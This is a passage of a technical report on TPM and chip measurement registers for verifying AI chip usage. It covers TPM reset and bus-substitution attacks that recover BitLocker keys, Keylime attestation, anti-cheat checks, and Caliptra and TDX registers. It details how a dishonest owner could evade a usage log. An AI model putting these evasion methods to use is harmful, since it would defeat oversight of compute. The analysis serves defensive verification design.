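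### Recovering a disk key in ten minutes

Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025), in *Not Discrete Enough*, tested whether Kauer's hardware reset still worked eighteen years later, on TPM 2.0 machines. It worked on both machines they tested, an Asrock B850 mainboard with a plug-in TPM and a Lenovo ThinkPad T480 laptop with a built-in one. On the laptop, they could reach the reset signal after removing the bottom cover, without taking the mainboard out. Both machines used the Infineon SLB9670 TPM, so the test doesn't show whether the reset works on other TPM models.

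The team attacked BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. The TPM releases BitLocker's key if PCRs 7 and 11 hold the expected values. The team started a laptop with Linux, as a thief might after stealing it. Linux normally gives PCR 7 a different value because its boot loader is verified with a different key. After resetting the TPM, the team rebuilt the value Windows would have given, and the TPM released the key. The attack took about ten minutes and cost much less than eavesdropping on the TPM's connection.

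Werling and colleagues needed one digest that was not in the log of the Linux boot, so they worked out how the firmware calculates it and computed it themselves. One remedy that Han and colleagues had suggested was to protect or remove the good measurements in the event log so that an attacker could not copy them. Werling and colleagues judged that hiding the measurements would be effective but would break the specification, because a remote verifier needs to see them. Their calculation suggests that hiding them would be less effective than it seems, because a boot measurement is the hash of known software or settings, and a forger who has these can often compute it without the log.

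The team rated a PIN as a strong defence because a thief who resets the TPM still does not know it. A PIN would not help a verifier who suspects the owner, since the owner knows it. The team rated encryption of the TPM's messages as ineffective because it does not protect the event log. BitLocker was also easier to deceive than a careful remote verifier would be, because the policy protecting its key depended only on the two registers, while a quote also includes the TPM's reset counters.

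### Messages replaced on the way to the TPM

An attacker with access to the board may not need a reset. A discrete TPM receives digests over a bus, a set of wires shared with other components. *TPM Genie* (Boone, 2018) describes a small device that sits between the computer and the TPM and changes the messages between them. When the firmware sends the digest of an altered component, the device can replace it with the digest of the original. The TPM then extends its register with the false digest and later signs the result.

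The reset counters do not reveal this substitution, because no reset occurs. The log in memory still has the true digest, but the owner can edit the log to match the register. In a usage log, a measuring agent could correctly report 450 units of work while the register receives 45.

TPMs have a defence against this, called an authenticated session. The computer and the TPM agree on a secret, and each attaches to its messages a short code computed from the message and the secret. A device on the bus that changes a message cannot compute the right code for the new version. But the specification made sessions optional for extends, and Boone found that developers generally left out optional sessions in all the software he examined. Sessions also fail to protect messages if the computer does not check the TPM's certificate when agreeing on the secret, because the device can then offer its own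 key and pose as the TPM.

Boone's review found more than thirty memory errors in the software that reads the TPM's replies, including six in Linux and thirteen in tboot. A device on the bus could use such an error to take over a computer after it had booted cleanly, and the measurements would not show it. Many of the errors arose because the software trusted the reply length that the TPM reported. The designer of a usage log would also have to treat messages from the register as possible attacks on the software that reads them.

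The Linux kernel now offers authenticated sessions for its own TPM commands. Its documentation page *TPM Security* treats substitution and reset as separate attacks. The authentication code on each message exposes a substituted digest. To expose a reset, the kernel derives its session key from the null seed, a random value that the TPM replaces at each reset, which is why Bottomley chose it. The kernel also publishes an identifier for the key, so that software started later can check that the key belongs to a genuine TPM and not to another device on the bus.

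That last check is circular because the software that performs it comes from the machine whose measurements are in doubt. A remote verifier cannot be certain which key the kernel used during the boot. The sessions can also slow extends by far more than the factor of four measured on the machine timed in 2024. On another machine, with an Infineon TPM, an extend took 4 to 5 milliseconds without a session and about 140 milliseconds with one.

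The feature is now off by default (Fenner, 2026, *Decorative Cryptography*). Sakkinen, who has since been revising it, thinks it needs rework but has only solvable problems.

### What a reset counter can prove

The reset counter that Goldman raised in reply to Bottomley can only detect a reset, but it gives a remote verifier stronger evidence than the sessions do because the TPM signs it. When a reset breaks a session, only the kernel detects the break, and a dishonest owner can run a kernel that ignores it.

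However, the verifier can use the counter only if it knows how many resets to expect. Suppose Monday's quote shows 41, and the owner reports one reboot on Tuesday for maintenance. The next quote should then show 42. If the owner instead reboots into altered software and then resets the TPM alone to hide it, the next quote shows 43. A verifier who knows from independent evidence that the machine rebooted only once can conclude that something is wrong. But if the owner claims that the machine crashed and rebooted a second time, the verifier cannot tell from the quote whether that is true.

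Sailer and colleagues proposed recording their boot counter in the log. Recording the reset count in the same way would not let the verifier detect this attack, because no approved firmware runs after the TPM alone is reset. The forger writes every entry in the new log and can include whatever count the verifier expects.

The verifier also has to check restartCount, but an ordinary sleep raises that counter just as a TPM Restart does. A verifier of servers could require owners to turn sleep off, and could treat any rise in either counter as the start of a new epoch. Each epoch would need an explanation, such as a maintenance record that the verifier can confirm from another source.

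Jason Gunthorpe, another kernel developer, doubted that Bottomley's proposal fitted what the TPM was designed to do. He argued that trust in the PCRs had always depended on a secure physical link between the TPM and the processor, including control of the reset line. Bottomley replied that TPM cryptography was supposed to protect messages in transit, and that a device on the bus was a lower-level case of this. He accepted that an attacker could still spoil the PCRs by adding extends, but he wanted to stop the attacker from bringing them to the expected values without the kernel noticing.

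Gunthorpe then pointed out that an attacker with physical access to the TPM could boot a hostile kernel, reset the TPM and supply the measurements of a trusted system, without needing to interfere with an honest kernel. Protected messages would therefore help only if every stage of the boot used them, starting with the firmware. Bottomley agreed, and planned to send the proposal to Microsoft and the firmware developers.

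They also disagreed about whom the TPM should guard against. Bottomley gave the example of a company that wants proof that a laptop held by an employee runs an approved operating system. Gunthorpe answered that remote checks began with data-centre servers, whose operators control the hardware. He called extending them to hardware that someone else controls "frankly, a bit of wishful thinking". He thought the system could withstand casual abuse but not a determined opponent with money.

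An AI cluster owner who wants to hide how the cluster is used would be such an opponent, so Gunthorpe's objection applies fully to a usage log kept in a TPM. He suggested that board designers bury the bus and the reset signal inside the circuit board, where they are hard to reach, which he considered a better answer than Bottomley's. He also suggested that the TPM issue an authorization at each boot, which the firmware would pass to the kernel and which would become invalid if the TPM reset. This second idea would need a new standard, and Gunthorpe expected that even it would make physical attacks more expensive but not impossible.

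### Discrete and firmware TPMs

A firmware TPM avoids the exposed connection because it runs inside the main processor package. It runs in the management engine on Intel machines and in the security processor on AMD machines, according to the FOSDEM talk *Recent TPM security enhancements to the Linux kernel* (2025). Neither has an external reset line that an attacker could drive separately, or a board-level bus on which an attacker could replace messages. Werling and colleagues therefore recommend firmware TPMs, or others integrated into the processor, for new designs.

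This reverses the usual ranking of TPMs. Boone notes that the Trusted Computing Group promoted discrete TPMs as the most secure kind because their makers harden them against physical probing. In 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky extracted secrets from an Infineon chip, but he needed acid to open it and a focused ion beam to reach its circuits. The wires leading to the chips were not well protected. The Linux kernel documentation still describes discrete TPMs as a requirement in most hardened environments, and warns that firmware TPMs face different attacks.

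In 2019, the TPM-FAIL attack recovered signing keys from Intel's firmware TPM and a discrete STMicroelectronics chip by timing their signatures. In 2023, the faulTPM attack extracted the secrets of AMD's firmware TPM by disturbing the processor's supply voltage. Losing an attestation key is worse than an unwanted reset, because a reset leaves a trace in the counters, while an owner who has the key can sign any register value with any counter value.

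Moving the TPM into the processor also does not fix faults in the rules for sleep and startup. All eleven configurations that Han and colleagues tested used TPMs from separate chip makers, so the study did not cover firmware TPMs. A firmware TPM that let software restart it with empty registers would have the same weakness, even without a reset line.

The safest arrangement for an AI chip would put the measuring circuit and its register on the same piece of silicon, with one reset that also restarts the computing units. An owner who cleared the register would then also stop the work in progress, and the circuit would be measuring again before new work began.

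## Remote checking in server fleets and online games

Despite Gunthorpe's doubts about checking hardware that someone else controls, companies now remotely check their customers' PCs as well as their own servers. Cloud operators check their own servers for intruders and want a compromised machine to fail. Game publishers check players' PCs for tampering, so the person using the machine may be a cheater who wants it to pass even though it is compromised. Many of the practical difficulties are the same, but the cases differ in who can vouch for the link between a TPM and its machine, and in what the verifier can withhold from a machine that fails.

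### How Keylime enrols a server

Keylime is an open-source system that checks large numbers of Linux machines through their TPMs. Charles Munson and Nabil Schear created it at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They told AFCEA, a defence electronics association, that Massachusetts had made it a core part of its cloud security and that IBM had adopted it.

An agent runs on each server and sends evidence. On other machines, a registrar records TPM keys and a verifier checks the evidence. The operator manages them with a command-line tool called the tenant.

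Enrolment involves two TPM keys. The endorsement key identifies the TPM, and the TPM's manufacturer normally issues a certificate for it. The attestation key signs quotes. Keylime has to establish that both belong to the same genuine TPM:

1. The agent sends the registrar both public keys, the certificate and an identifier for the server.
2. The registrar encrypts a secret so that only a TPM with both private keys can recover it, and the agent proves that its TPM has done so.
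3. The tenant checks the certificate against a list of accepted TPM manufacturers.
4. The operator gives the verifier the attestation key and a policy, which lists the acceptable boot components and files.

Keylime's *Threat Model* relies on the certificate check to exclude imitation TPMs, and on the encrypted secret to exclude attestation keys from elsewhere.

The verifier never repeats this procedure during ordinary checks, so an intruder who controlled the registrar could make the verifier accept quotes signed with the wrong key. Red Hat's *Keylime's durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) proposes recording each link between an endorsement key and an attestation key in a tamper-resistant ledger. An auditor could then work out which past results depended on a link later found to be false, though the ledger would not prevent false links.

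### Polling a running server

Once a server is enrolled, the verifier polls it repeatedly. Each time, the verifier sends a nonce and a list of PCRs, and the server's agent returns a quote with the boot log and the IMA list, as *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes. The operator chooses the polling interval, which is two seconds in a sample record in the Keylime documentation. In an example from Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for runtime monitoring*, a server fails a check two seconds after passing one.

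Such short intervals are practical because the verifier continues from the register value it confirmed at the last check and processes only the new IMA entries.

*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) reports that Keylime can detect a policy violation from the IMA list and quote in under one second. It also reports that IMA did not noticeably slow compilation of the Linux kernel, a job that runs many programs and reads many files, even with a policy that measured all of this activity.

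A longer interval between checks delays detection but doesn't lose log entries unless someone resets the TPM. It also reduces the verifier's workload. A fleet of 100,000 servers would need 50,000 checks per second at a two-second interval and about 167 per second at a ten-minute interval.

Published accounts give little information about costs at that scale. Peters and Almasi (2021), engineers at Red Hat and IBM, described how IBM used Keylime to check boot measurements in its cloud. IBM planned to extend the checks to its entire fleet, but Keylime first needed work to handle more machines. The account gives neither the number of servers nor the cost of a check. IBM had not yet turned on IMA, so its experience could not show how often ordinary software changes would cause false alarms.

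### What happens when a server fails

When a server fails a check, Keylime's verifier sends revocation messages to other systems. In the bare-metal study, this meant revoking the keys for the server's network and disk encryption, which isolated the server. SUSE, a Linux company, says operators can also have Keylime run their own scripts after a failure. IBM required each machine to pass the check before it ran any customer's work, and withdrew machines that failed later.

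These responses work because the cloud operator controls both the server and what the server needs, such as keys and customers. An outside verifier of AI chips could isolate a server this way only if the owner had agreed to depend on something the verifier controls.

Automatic responses also make false alarms harmful. Keylime's *Attestation Security* treats a false failure as a successful attack, just like a false pass, because it could set off failures throughout a network. An attacker who could not hide malicious software might still do harm by making sound servers fail attestation.

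Some false alarms come from the verifier. In one version of Keylime, a server that opened several measured files in quick succession could fail verification even though its log and quote were correct. The verifier processed the new IMA entries incorrectly, so its computed value no longer matched the PCR. Red Hat closed the bug report in May 2023 after a fix.

Even a correct alarm can be hard to interpret. In Red Hat's monitoring example, the server's status is "Invalid Quote", which suggests a bad signature, but the detailed code shows that the server had loaded a file whose digest was not on the list of acceptable files. *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge* (Sturmann and Peters, 2025) lists clearer results among operators' remaining needs, along with easier ways to write policies and handle updates.

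### Keeping reference values up to date

Keylime has a script that hashes the files on a machine and writes the digests to a policy file. By default it covers the whole file system. *Keylime's Runtime Integrity Monitoring* recommends running the script on an encrypted computer with no connection to the internet. The script would list any malware already on the computer as acceptable.

The operator can exclude paths from checking, such as directories whose contents change constantly. If the IMA policy covers those paths, the kernel still records the programs that run from them, but the verifier does not check their digests. A malicious program in an excluded directory would pass, although an investigator could find its entry in the log afterwards.

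Each software update makes part of the policy obsolete, and the verifier cannot distinguish the updated files from an intruder's. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) addresses this problem. If a thousand servers install a new version of a common library overnight and nobody has added its digest to the policy, all of them may fail at the next poll. If an intruder also altered one of the servers that night, the genuine alarm would be hidden among 999 false ones.

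Operating-system updates caused false positives in a 2025 case study of Keylime by Ruffin and colleagues, cited in *PRA-TLS* (2026), a proposal for a new attestation protocol.

An operator can add the new digests before the update and remove the old ones afterwards. During the changeover, the verifier has to accept both versions, even if the old one has a flaw the update was meant to fix. The operator also has to know about every update in advance, which is difficult if servers install them automatically from a public source.

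Signatures reduce this work. If the software's supplier signs each file, a verifier that trusts the signing key can accept a digest it has not seen before. The 2021 study on updates proposes placing a trusted repository between the public software source and the servers. The repository supplies modified packages with signatures for the files that an update changes, so the verifier can recognize those changes as legitimate.

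However, a signature stays valid after a program becomes obsolete. Keylime's security documentation warns that an attacker can install an old boot loader with a known flaw, and secure boot will accept it because an authorized supplier signed it. Suppliers are reluctant to revoke the signing key because many machines would fail to boot. Keylime therefore advises operators to check the boot loader's digest against a list of current versions. A list takes more work to maintain than a signing key, but it lets the operator reject one old version without rejecting everything from the same supplier.

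An auditor who examines an old result also needs to know which reference values applied at the time. Red Hat's ledger would keep a dated record of each policy as well as of the keys. Without that record, an operator could add a forbidden program to the policy for a day and then remove it, and the server would still pass every check.

### Standard procedures for network devices

The Internet Engineering Task Force has published common procedures for checks on routers and switches. One is the workflow described by Fedorkow and colleagues from Juniper Networks, Cisco and the US National Security Agency. The workflow represents a consensus of the task force's members but is not a formal standard.

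A companion document, *A YANG Data Model for Challenge-Response-Based Remote Attestation (CHARRA) Procedures* (Bhandari, Voit and colleagues, 2024), defines the commands for retrieving TPM evidence and event logs from a device. YANG is a language for describing the data and commands that network equipment offers. A shared format lets an operator use one verifier for routers from several manufacturers.

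Work on servers continues with a 2026 draft from MITRE, a US research organization. The *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* separates evidence about stored software from evidence about running software and has a section on AI workloads. Standard procedures exist for these checks, but *Evolution of Remote Attestation*, a review by Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck of 110 papers from 2020 to 2025, describes adoption as still limited in "zero trust" networks, which are supposed to check a device's condition before granting access.

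### Anti-cheat checks on players' PCs

In August 2025, Activision began introducing TPM 2.0 and secure boot as part of Call of Duty's anti-cheat system. It did not require either at first, according to the *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) for that season. It required both on PCs with Black Ops 7, starting with the game's test release in October. Electronic Arts imposed similar requirements for Battlefield 6, according to TechRadar's *Activision's Call of Duty Black Ops 7 also has TPM 2.0*.

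Activision planned to add remote attestation when Black Ops 7 launched on 14 November. Microsoft's Azure servers would check the PC's TPM and secure boot settings, so the result would no longer depend on software running on the player's machine. Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) for the test release explains that the change was needed because a cheater could bypass or fake a local check. The announcement does not specify which PCRs or log entries the servers examine.

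These checks can show how the PC started, including whether secure boot was on, but a player may start a cheating program hours later without changing the boot log. Activision therefore also uses machine learning to look for suspicious aim and movement during play, which can catch players who pass the TPM check. A verifier of AI chips would need a second source of evidence, such as power measurements, to monitor the chips' work in a comparable way.

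Players whose TPM or secure boot was off could not play. Activision published instructions for the ten motherboard makers most common among its players. Some people had to update their firmware first, and Activision warned them that mistakes could damage the PC and that it would not be responsible for the damage. In September 2025, some manufacturers were still preparing updates to make their boards work with the remote check, so an honest player might need a manufacturer to fix a problem unrelated to cheating.

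TechSpot noted that the requirements also effectively restricted both games to Windows, which shut out Linux-based devices such as the Steam Deck. A cloud operator has to repair or replace any of its own servers that it rejects, while a game publisher can leave most of that work to the player, though it risks losing customers.

In Call of Duty's *Ready for Launch* (2025), Activision claimed that nearly 99% of games in the October test had been free of cheaters and that the median time to detect a cheater had fallen to under three matches. Remote attestation had not started yet, so these figures are not evidence of how well it works. They also don't isolate the effect of requiring a TPM, because Activision was testing new detection and enforcement systems at the same time. Cheat makers look for ways around each new check, so results from a short test may not last.

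### A genuine quote from the wrong machine

A valid quote shows that a genuine TPM signed it, but not that the TPM is in the machine being checked. Server A can run forbidden software and answer the verifier with a fresh quote and log from a clean server B. Sailer and colleagues called this masquerading, and it is now usually known as a relay attack.

Under Keylime's default enrolment, server A could enrol under its own name with the keys of server B's TPM. The verifier would from then on poll B's TPM without detecting the substitution. This is possible because the manufacturer's certificate identifies a TPM but contains nothing about the computer it is in, a deliberate choice by the Trusted Computing Group. The agent supplies the server's identifier, and Keylime does not check it by default.

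The operator can prevent this by reading the endorsement key directly from each server before enrolling it, or by keeping an inventory that matches each server's name to its key. It can also use factory certificates that include the device's serial number, as Fedorkow and colleagues recommend for routers. A quote from B would then fail as evidence about A, because B's key would not match A's record.

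Whoever compiles the inventory has to be honest. A cloud operator can have its own technicians do it. If the owner is the suspect, the manufacturer or an inspector would have to record the keys, preferably before the owner takes delivery. A game publisher can't record keys before delivery because players buy their PCs from shops or build them from parts.

*PRA-TLS* ties the evidence to a machine through a secret in its processor. Intel's SGX lets a program run in a protected area of memory that the rest of the computer cannot read. Two protected programs can derive the same secret key only if they run on the same processor. One program encrypts the nonce before the TPM evidence is returned, and the other tries to decrypt it. If the evidence comes from another server, decryption fails.

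*PRA-TLS* checks the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of the messages, and reports no successful relay. But the model treats the exchange with the TPM as an internal step of trusted software, so it does not cover an owner who rewires the machine to connect that software to a TPM elsewhere. In the prototype, the extra steps raised the median time to open a connection from 2.8 milliseconds to 1.3 seconds. That delay would matter little for a daily check.

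Virtual machines make the problem worse because their TPMs are often software. If a cloud provider copies a virtual machine, it may copy the TPM too, leaving two machines with the same keys. Keylime's security documentation warns that a malicious provider could mix messages from the copies to confuse the verifier. It also says that nobody certifies virtual TPMs against the specification, so customers usually have to trust the provider that these TPMs behave correctly.

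Enrolment also cannot reveal a machine that the owner never declared. An owner could enrol a thousand servers honestly, let all of them pass, and run the forbidden work on another hundred. The verifier would need outside information, such as sales records or inspections, to find the undeclared servers.

### Exceptions and privacy

Each exception that makes a fleet easier to run also gives a dishonest owner a way to hide what the machines run. Besides excluded paths, Keylime has a setting that makes the verifier ignore the kernel's warnings that a file may have changed after its measurement. An operator who keeps getting harmless warnings can reasonably turn it on, but a dishonest owner under examination would ask for the same exception and then run altered scripts. The outside verifier would have to control the policy, or at least keep a dated copy of every exception.

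An IMA list also reveals the names of the measured programs on a server, and the owner can't leave out the confidential ones without causing a mismatch. This is a problem when several customers share a server. *Privacy-Preserving Container Attestation* (Ferro, Bravi and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution for containers, which are packaged programs that run separately on one operating system. The system gives each customer access only to information about its own container and the components that container depends on.

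An AI company would have similar concerns about a verifier that could see its training software. A verifier that checked only a few registers, as in the games, would learn less about that software, but also less about what the machine did after it started.

### When a machine stops answering

A server may stop answering because it has crashed, the network has failed or its owner has unplugged it, and the verifier cannot tell which from the silence alone. Keylime lets the operator set how long to wait for a reply, how often to retry and how many retries to allow. The wait between retries can grow after each failure, for example from two seconds to four and then eight, so that a brief network fault does not cause an alarm or a flood of requests.

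Keylime also records the times of the last quote and the last successful check separately. If the quote is recent but the successful check is old, the server is responding but failing its checks. If both are old, the server has stopped responding.

If the server comes back, the verifier can often recover what it missed. Suppose a server stops answering at noon and returns at 18:00:

| What the verifier receives at 18:00 | What it can establish about the six hours |
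|---|---|
| Same reset counters, and a log that continues the old one | Every entry the agent recorded, but only rough times |
| A higher reset counter, with a saved log and a quote from before the reset | The entries covered by that quote |
| A higher reset counter and no saved log | Only the entries since the last reset |
| Nothing | Nothing after the last successful check |

When a machine stops responding, the verifier therefore loses time but no evidence, as long as nobody has reset or cleared the TPM. Rules for unresponsive machines should be much stricter when the machine comes back after a reset than when it comes back with an unbroken log.

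Servers crash, so the rules must allow for some resets, but even a small allowance adds up in a large fleet. If the rules excused one unexplained day per server each month, the owner of 1,000 servers could hide 1,000 server-days of work a month, about 3% of the fleet's capacity. The owner could also use all those days at once and hide a full day of work by the whole fleet. A limit on how many servers may stop reporting at the same time would prevent this.

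The verifier also needs a way to respond when a machine fails to report. A cloud operator stops sending it customers, and a game publisher refuses to let the player into a match. Both can do this automatically because they control something the machine needs. AI chips can keep computing without the verifier's cooperation, so the owner would have to agree in advance to consequences such as an inspection within a fixed number of days or a presumption that the chips ran at full capacity while they weren't reporting.

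## Measurement registers in data-centre processors and AI accelerators

A server's TPM records what the server booted, but a usage log would have to record work done by the server's AI chips. Chip makers have started to put measurement registers into data-centre chips themselves. Caliptra, an open-source security block, has registers much like a TPM's. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) gives each protected virtual machine its own set. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs return signed measurements, though NVIDIA's documents do not describe a register that software can extend. The designers of all three wanted to identify firmware, software and settings, not to count computation.

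### Caliptra's registers

Caliptra is a root of trust, the part of a chip that the chip's other security checks depend on. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-hardware group that maintains it, wants data-centre processors, GPUs, network cards and drives to include the same design. Caliptra takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre of silicon and has its own small processor, which the rest of the chip cannot access.

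Because it sits inside the chip, it has no exposed bus like the one on which Boone's device replaced messages to a TPM. The threat model covers attacks that leave the chip's package closed, such as disturbing the supply voltage, but excludes attacks that open it. An owner with a well-equipped laboratory could carry out attacks that the model excludes.

Caliptra has 32 PCRs of 384 bits each:

| PCR | What extends it | What it holds |
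|---|---|---|
| 0 | Caliptra's permanent startup code | The first firmware stage and security settings now in use |
| 1 | The same code | Every such stage and setting since the last cold boot |
| 2 | The first firmware stage | The main firmware now in use |
| 3 | The same stage | Every main firmware since the last cold boot |
| 4 to 30 | The main firmware, on request | Whatever the caller supplies |
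| 31 | The startup code and the main firmware | Measurements of the chip's other code and settings |

According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification* for version 1.0, to extend a PCR, a circuit copies the PCR's old value into the hash engine and locks it there. The firmware supplies the new data, and the circuit stores the resulting hash in the same PCR.

A chip maker could use the 27 registers from PCR 4 to PCR 30 for other purposes, including a usage log, but would need a rule about who may extend the usage register. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1* restricts the command for PCR 31 to the chip's most privileged caller but states no such restriction on the ordinary extend command. If other software could extend a usage register, it could add false entries, or fill a register that the measuring circuit had left empty, as on the Surface tablet.

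Caliptra measures its own firmware but relies on the rest of the chip to measure everything else. As in measured boot on a PC, each stage of the chip's firmware measures the next. Caliptra's startup code can store up to eight of these measurements before the main firmware loads. If the chip sends more, the specification requires attestation to be disabled until the next cold boot.

Disabling attestation erases the secret from which the signing keys are derived, so later quotes fail the certificate check. The rest of the chip keeps running because the command is meant to let a faulty chip boot for diagnosis. As with a TPM in failure mode, computation continues without a valid record.

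### Quotes and logs

To request a quote, the verifier sends a 32-byte nonce. Caliptra's hardware then computes

PCR hash = H(PCR0, PCR1, ..., PCR31, nonce)

and signs the result. The firmware supplies only the nonce. At 400 MHz, the signature takes about 2.3 milliseconds, less than a single extend takes on the TPMs that Linux developers timed. Version 2 also offers quotes signed with the quantum-resistant algorithm ML-DSA.

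The reply contains all 32 PCR values and the signature. Caliptra handles one command at a time, so another extend should not occur between reading the values and signing them. This avoids the mismatches that a TPM quote can produce while a log is still growing.

But Caliptra does not keep that log. Its internal log covers only the extends it makes itself while booting, and CHIPS Alliance notes that it excludes extends requested by other software. The log is also lost at a cold reset or firmware update, so software has to save a copy beforehand if a verifier will later want to recompute PCR 3. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for version 2.1 of the startup code, still lists a description of the in-memory logs as unfinished work.

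The quote's certificates lead back to an identity key that Caliptra derives from a secret in the chip's fuses. The owner can program more random values into the chip, which changes its second identity but not its first. An outside verifier would therefore need to identify each chip by the manufacturer's certificate for the first identity. Otherwise, an owner could split one chip's history between two identities, making it look like two chips that were each used only part of the time.

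### How Caliptra records firmware updates

Caliptra lets a data-centre operator update a chip's security firmware without stopping the machine, and it keeps evidence of the previous firmware.

Suppose version B of the main firmware has a serious flaw. One chip goes from version A straight to C, while another goes from A to B and then to C. Both now run C, so both have the same value in PCR 2. Their values in PCR 3 differ:

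| Chip | PCR 2 | PCR 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A, then C | H(0 \|\| C) | H(H(0 \|\| A) \|\| C) |
| A, then B, then C | H(0 \|\| C) | H(H(H(0 \|\| A) \|\| B) \|\| C) |

These registers also cover the firmware's manifest (a signed list of its parts), which the table omits. At each update, the startup code clears PCR 2 so that it will hold only the new version, but does not clear PCR 3. If the new firmware fails its signature check, neither register changes, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v1.0*.

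CHIPS Alliance uses this example to show how a verifier can rule out version B. B could have altered measurements in Caliptra's ordinary memory while it was running, but it could not have removed its own digest from PCR 3. Version C reads PCR 3 from the hardware and includes it in a certificate. The verifier can conclude that B has not run since the last cold boot if it trusts C and the log matches PCR 3. A usage register that kept its value through a firmware update would need the same kind of evidence.

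The specification also requires a restart counter for each of the chip's other components. Suppose a component boots firmware A, restarts once with A, then restarts with firmware B and restarts twice more. The counter starts at 0, reaches 2 when the component changes to B, and ends at 4. The log needs only two entries, (0, A) and (2, B). From these and the final count, the verifier can work out the whole sequence of measurements: A, A, B, B, B.

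This count does not need its own signature. If the owner reported 3 instead of 4, the verifier would compute the register value for A, A, B, B, which would not match. The log can therefore stay short without losing the number of restarts, unlike the IMA list, which loses the count because it drops repeated entries. A usage log could save space in the same way if a chip produced many identical entries in a row.

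### What a reset of Caliptra leaves behind

Caliptra's firmware can clear a PCR to zero unless it has locked that PCR, and a lock lasts until the power is cycled. The version 1.0 runtime specification lists no command that lets software elsewhere on the chip clear a PCR. Both the manufacturer and the owner have to sign Caliptra's firmware, so an owner would need the manufacturer's signature to install a version that clears the registers.

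Caliptra's reply to a quote request includes 32 reset counters, one for each PCR. But the signed hash covers only the PCR values and the nonce, so software that relays the reply could apparently change a counter from 3 to 0 without invalidating the signature. A TPM signs its reset counts, which makes them much better evidence. Caliptra also has a command that raises a PCR's counter, but the command's description does not specify when software should use it or whether the count survives a loss of power.

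The component restart counters start from zero at a cold boot, so an owner could still hide an epoch by cutting the power to the chip and restarting it with approved firmware. PCRs 0 and 1 record the chip's security settings, including whether debugging is locked, but not how many times the chip has started.

The server's TPM might not reveal the restart either. If an owner can restart an accelerator card while the server stays on, the TPM's resetCount does not change. A verifier would need a signed, persistent boot count from the accelerator itself.

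Caliptra has counters that survive power loss. They are fuses that prevent the chip from returning to old firmware, and each bank of fuses must be able to count to at least 64. That is enough for occasional security updates, but a counter of that size would run out in about nine weeks if it counted one boot a day.

Version 2 also counts how often software uses certain encryption keys. The software keeps each encrypted key and its count outside Caliptra, while Caliptra stores the latest count in a small internal table. If somebody supplies an older copy of the key, Caliptra can detect it because its count is lower than the one in the table. Caliptra can also refuse a key that software has used too many times. This is a small working example of metering with a limit, although it measures encryption rather than AI computation. It also covers only one epoch, because every reset replaces the key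 that protects these copies and makes them all unusable.

NCC Group (2023), a security company, spent 30 person-days reviewing Caliptra's startup code and firmware and confirmed that the Caliptra team had correctly fixed every problem it reported. The review came before version 2 and could not cover mistakes a chip maker might later make when connecting Caliptra to the rest of a chip.

### Which accelerators include Caliptra

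According to the July 2025 specification, Google and Microsoft have committed to including Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. Google and Microsoft both design AI accelerators, so their commitments may cover those chips too, but the specification does not name any products or establish that any accelerator had shipped with Caliptra by late 2026.

NVIDIA, AMD and Microsoft are among the specification's contributors. NVIDIA's contribution shows an interest in the design but does not establish that its GPUs contain it. A verifier could determine whether a particular chip does by requesting a quote and checking that its certificates lead back to the chip's manufacturer.

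### Runtime registers in Intel TDX

Customers who use a virtual machine remotely normally have to trust its host, the software that runs the machine and can read its memory. TDX, a feature of Intel's server processors, protects that memory from the host and lets customers request signed evidence of what the machine is running.

Some measurements are complete before the virtual machine starts. Others go into four runtime measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, which software inside the machine can extend as it boots and runs. According to *tsm*, a set of proposed Linux changes (Ortiz, 2024), these registers are separate from the ones the host can access, and the signed reports include them. Arm and RISC-V, two other processor families, have similar designs.

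In the discussion of Ortiz's proposal, another developer, whose team wanted to record its workloads in RTMR3, wrote that the register was unused without the change. Like the existing TPM interface, the proposed one took only a digest and left the readable log to other software. The developer did not object to the kernel accepting log entries too, but he did not want to delay the change for months to solve a problem that TPMs had not solved. The Linux kernel documentation (2025) describes an interface, introduced in Linux 6.16, that lets software in the virtual machine read the measurement registers.

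The firmware's log is in the virtual machine's own memory. According to notes on Arm's version, reproduced on Rust Digger, boot loaders extend the register and write the log entry with a single call, and Linux then avoids overwriting the log. Events after boot need a separate log. In another discussion, titled *tsm*, a developer suggested keeping the firmware's log for events before Linux starts and giving users a separate log for each register. Without a common format, a verifier has to combine logs that different software wrote in different ways.

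Software cannot reset a runtime register to zero while the virtual machine is running. This prevents the attack in which the operating system resets a TPM and then replays a clean log. The owner can clear the registers only by ending the virtual machine, which also stops its software.

When the virtual machine ends, its registers disappear. A new virtual machine starts with fresh registers, even if it has the same name and disk, and its report does not show how many machines ran before it. Suppose an owner runs four virtual machines in turn, and each correctly records 45 units of work. If the owner shows the verifier only the last machine, its log will match its register and give a total of 45 units instead of 180. To catch this, the verifier would have to know from another source how many virtual machines had run.

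TDX also protects the wrong party for metering, because it protects a customer's virtual machine from the company that owns the server. If the owner of the AI chips also writes the software inside the virtual machine, that software is the measuring agent, and its entries may be false. The owner could also run the job outside TDX. RTMR3 would be useful for metering only if an approved measuring agent controlled access to it and the chips could not work without that agent.

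TDX also keeps a log of updates to the TDX module, the Intel software that manages protected virtual machines. The host can update this module without a reboot, but according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, an administrator must first check how many updates remain. If none do, the log may be full, and the machine has to reboot before it can accept another update. TDX therefore appears to block updates when the log is full instead of silently dropping records of them. An AI chip could likewise refuse new jobs when its usage log is full, but this would work only if a reboot couldn't erase the log before a verifier had collected it.

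### What an NVIDIA GPU signs

An NVIDIA GPU that supports confidential computing can return a signed report listing measurements, each with an index, type, size and value. The GPU uses SPDM, an industry protocol for identifying hardware components and reporting their measurements.

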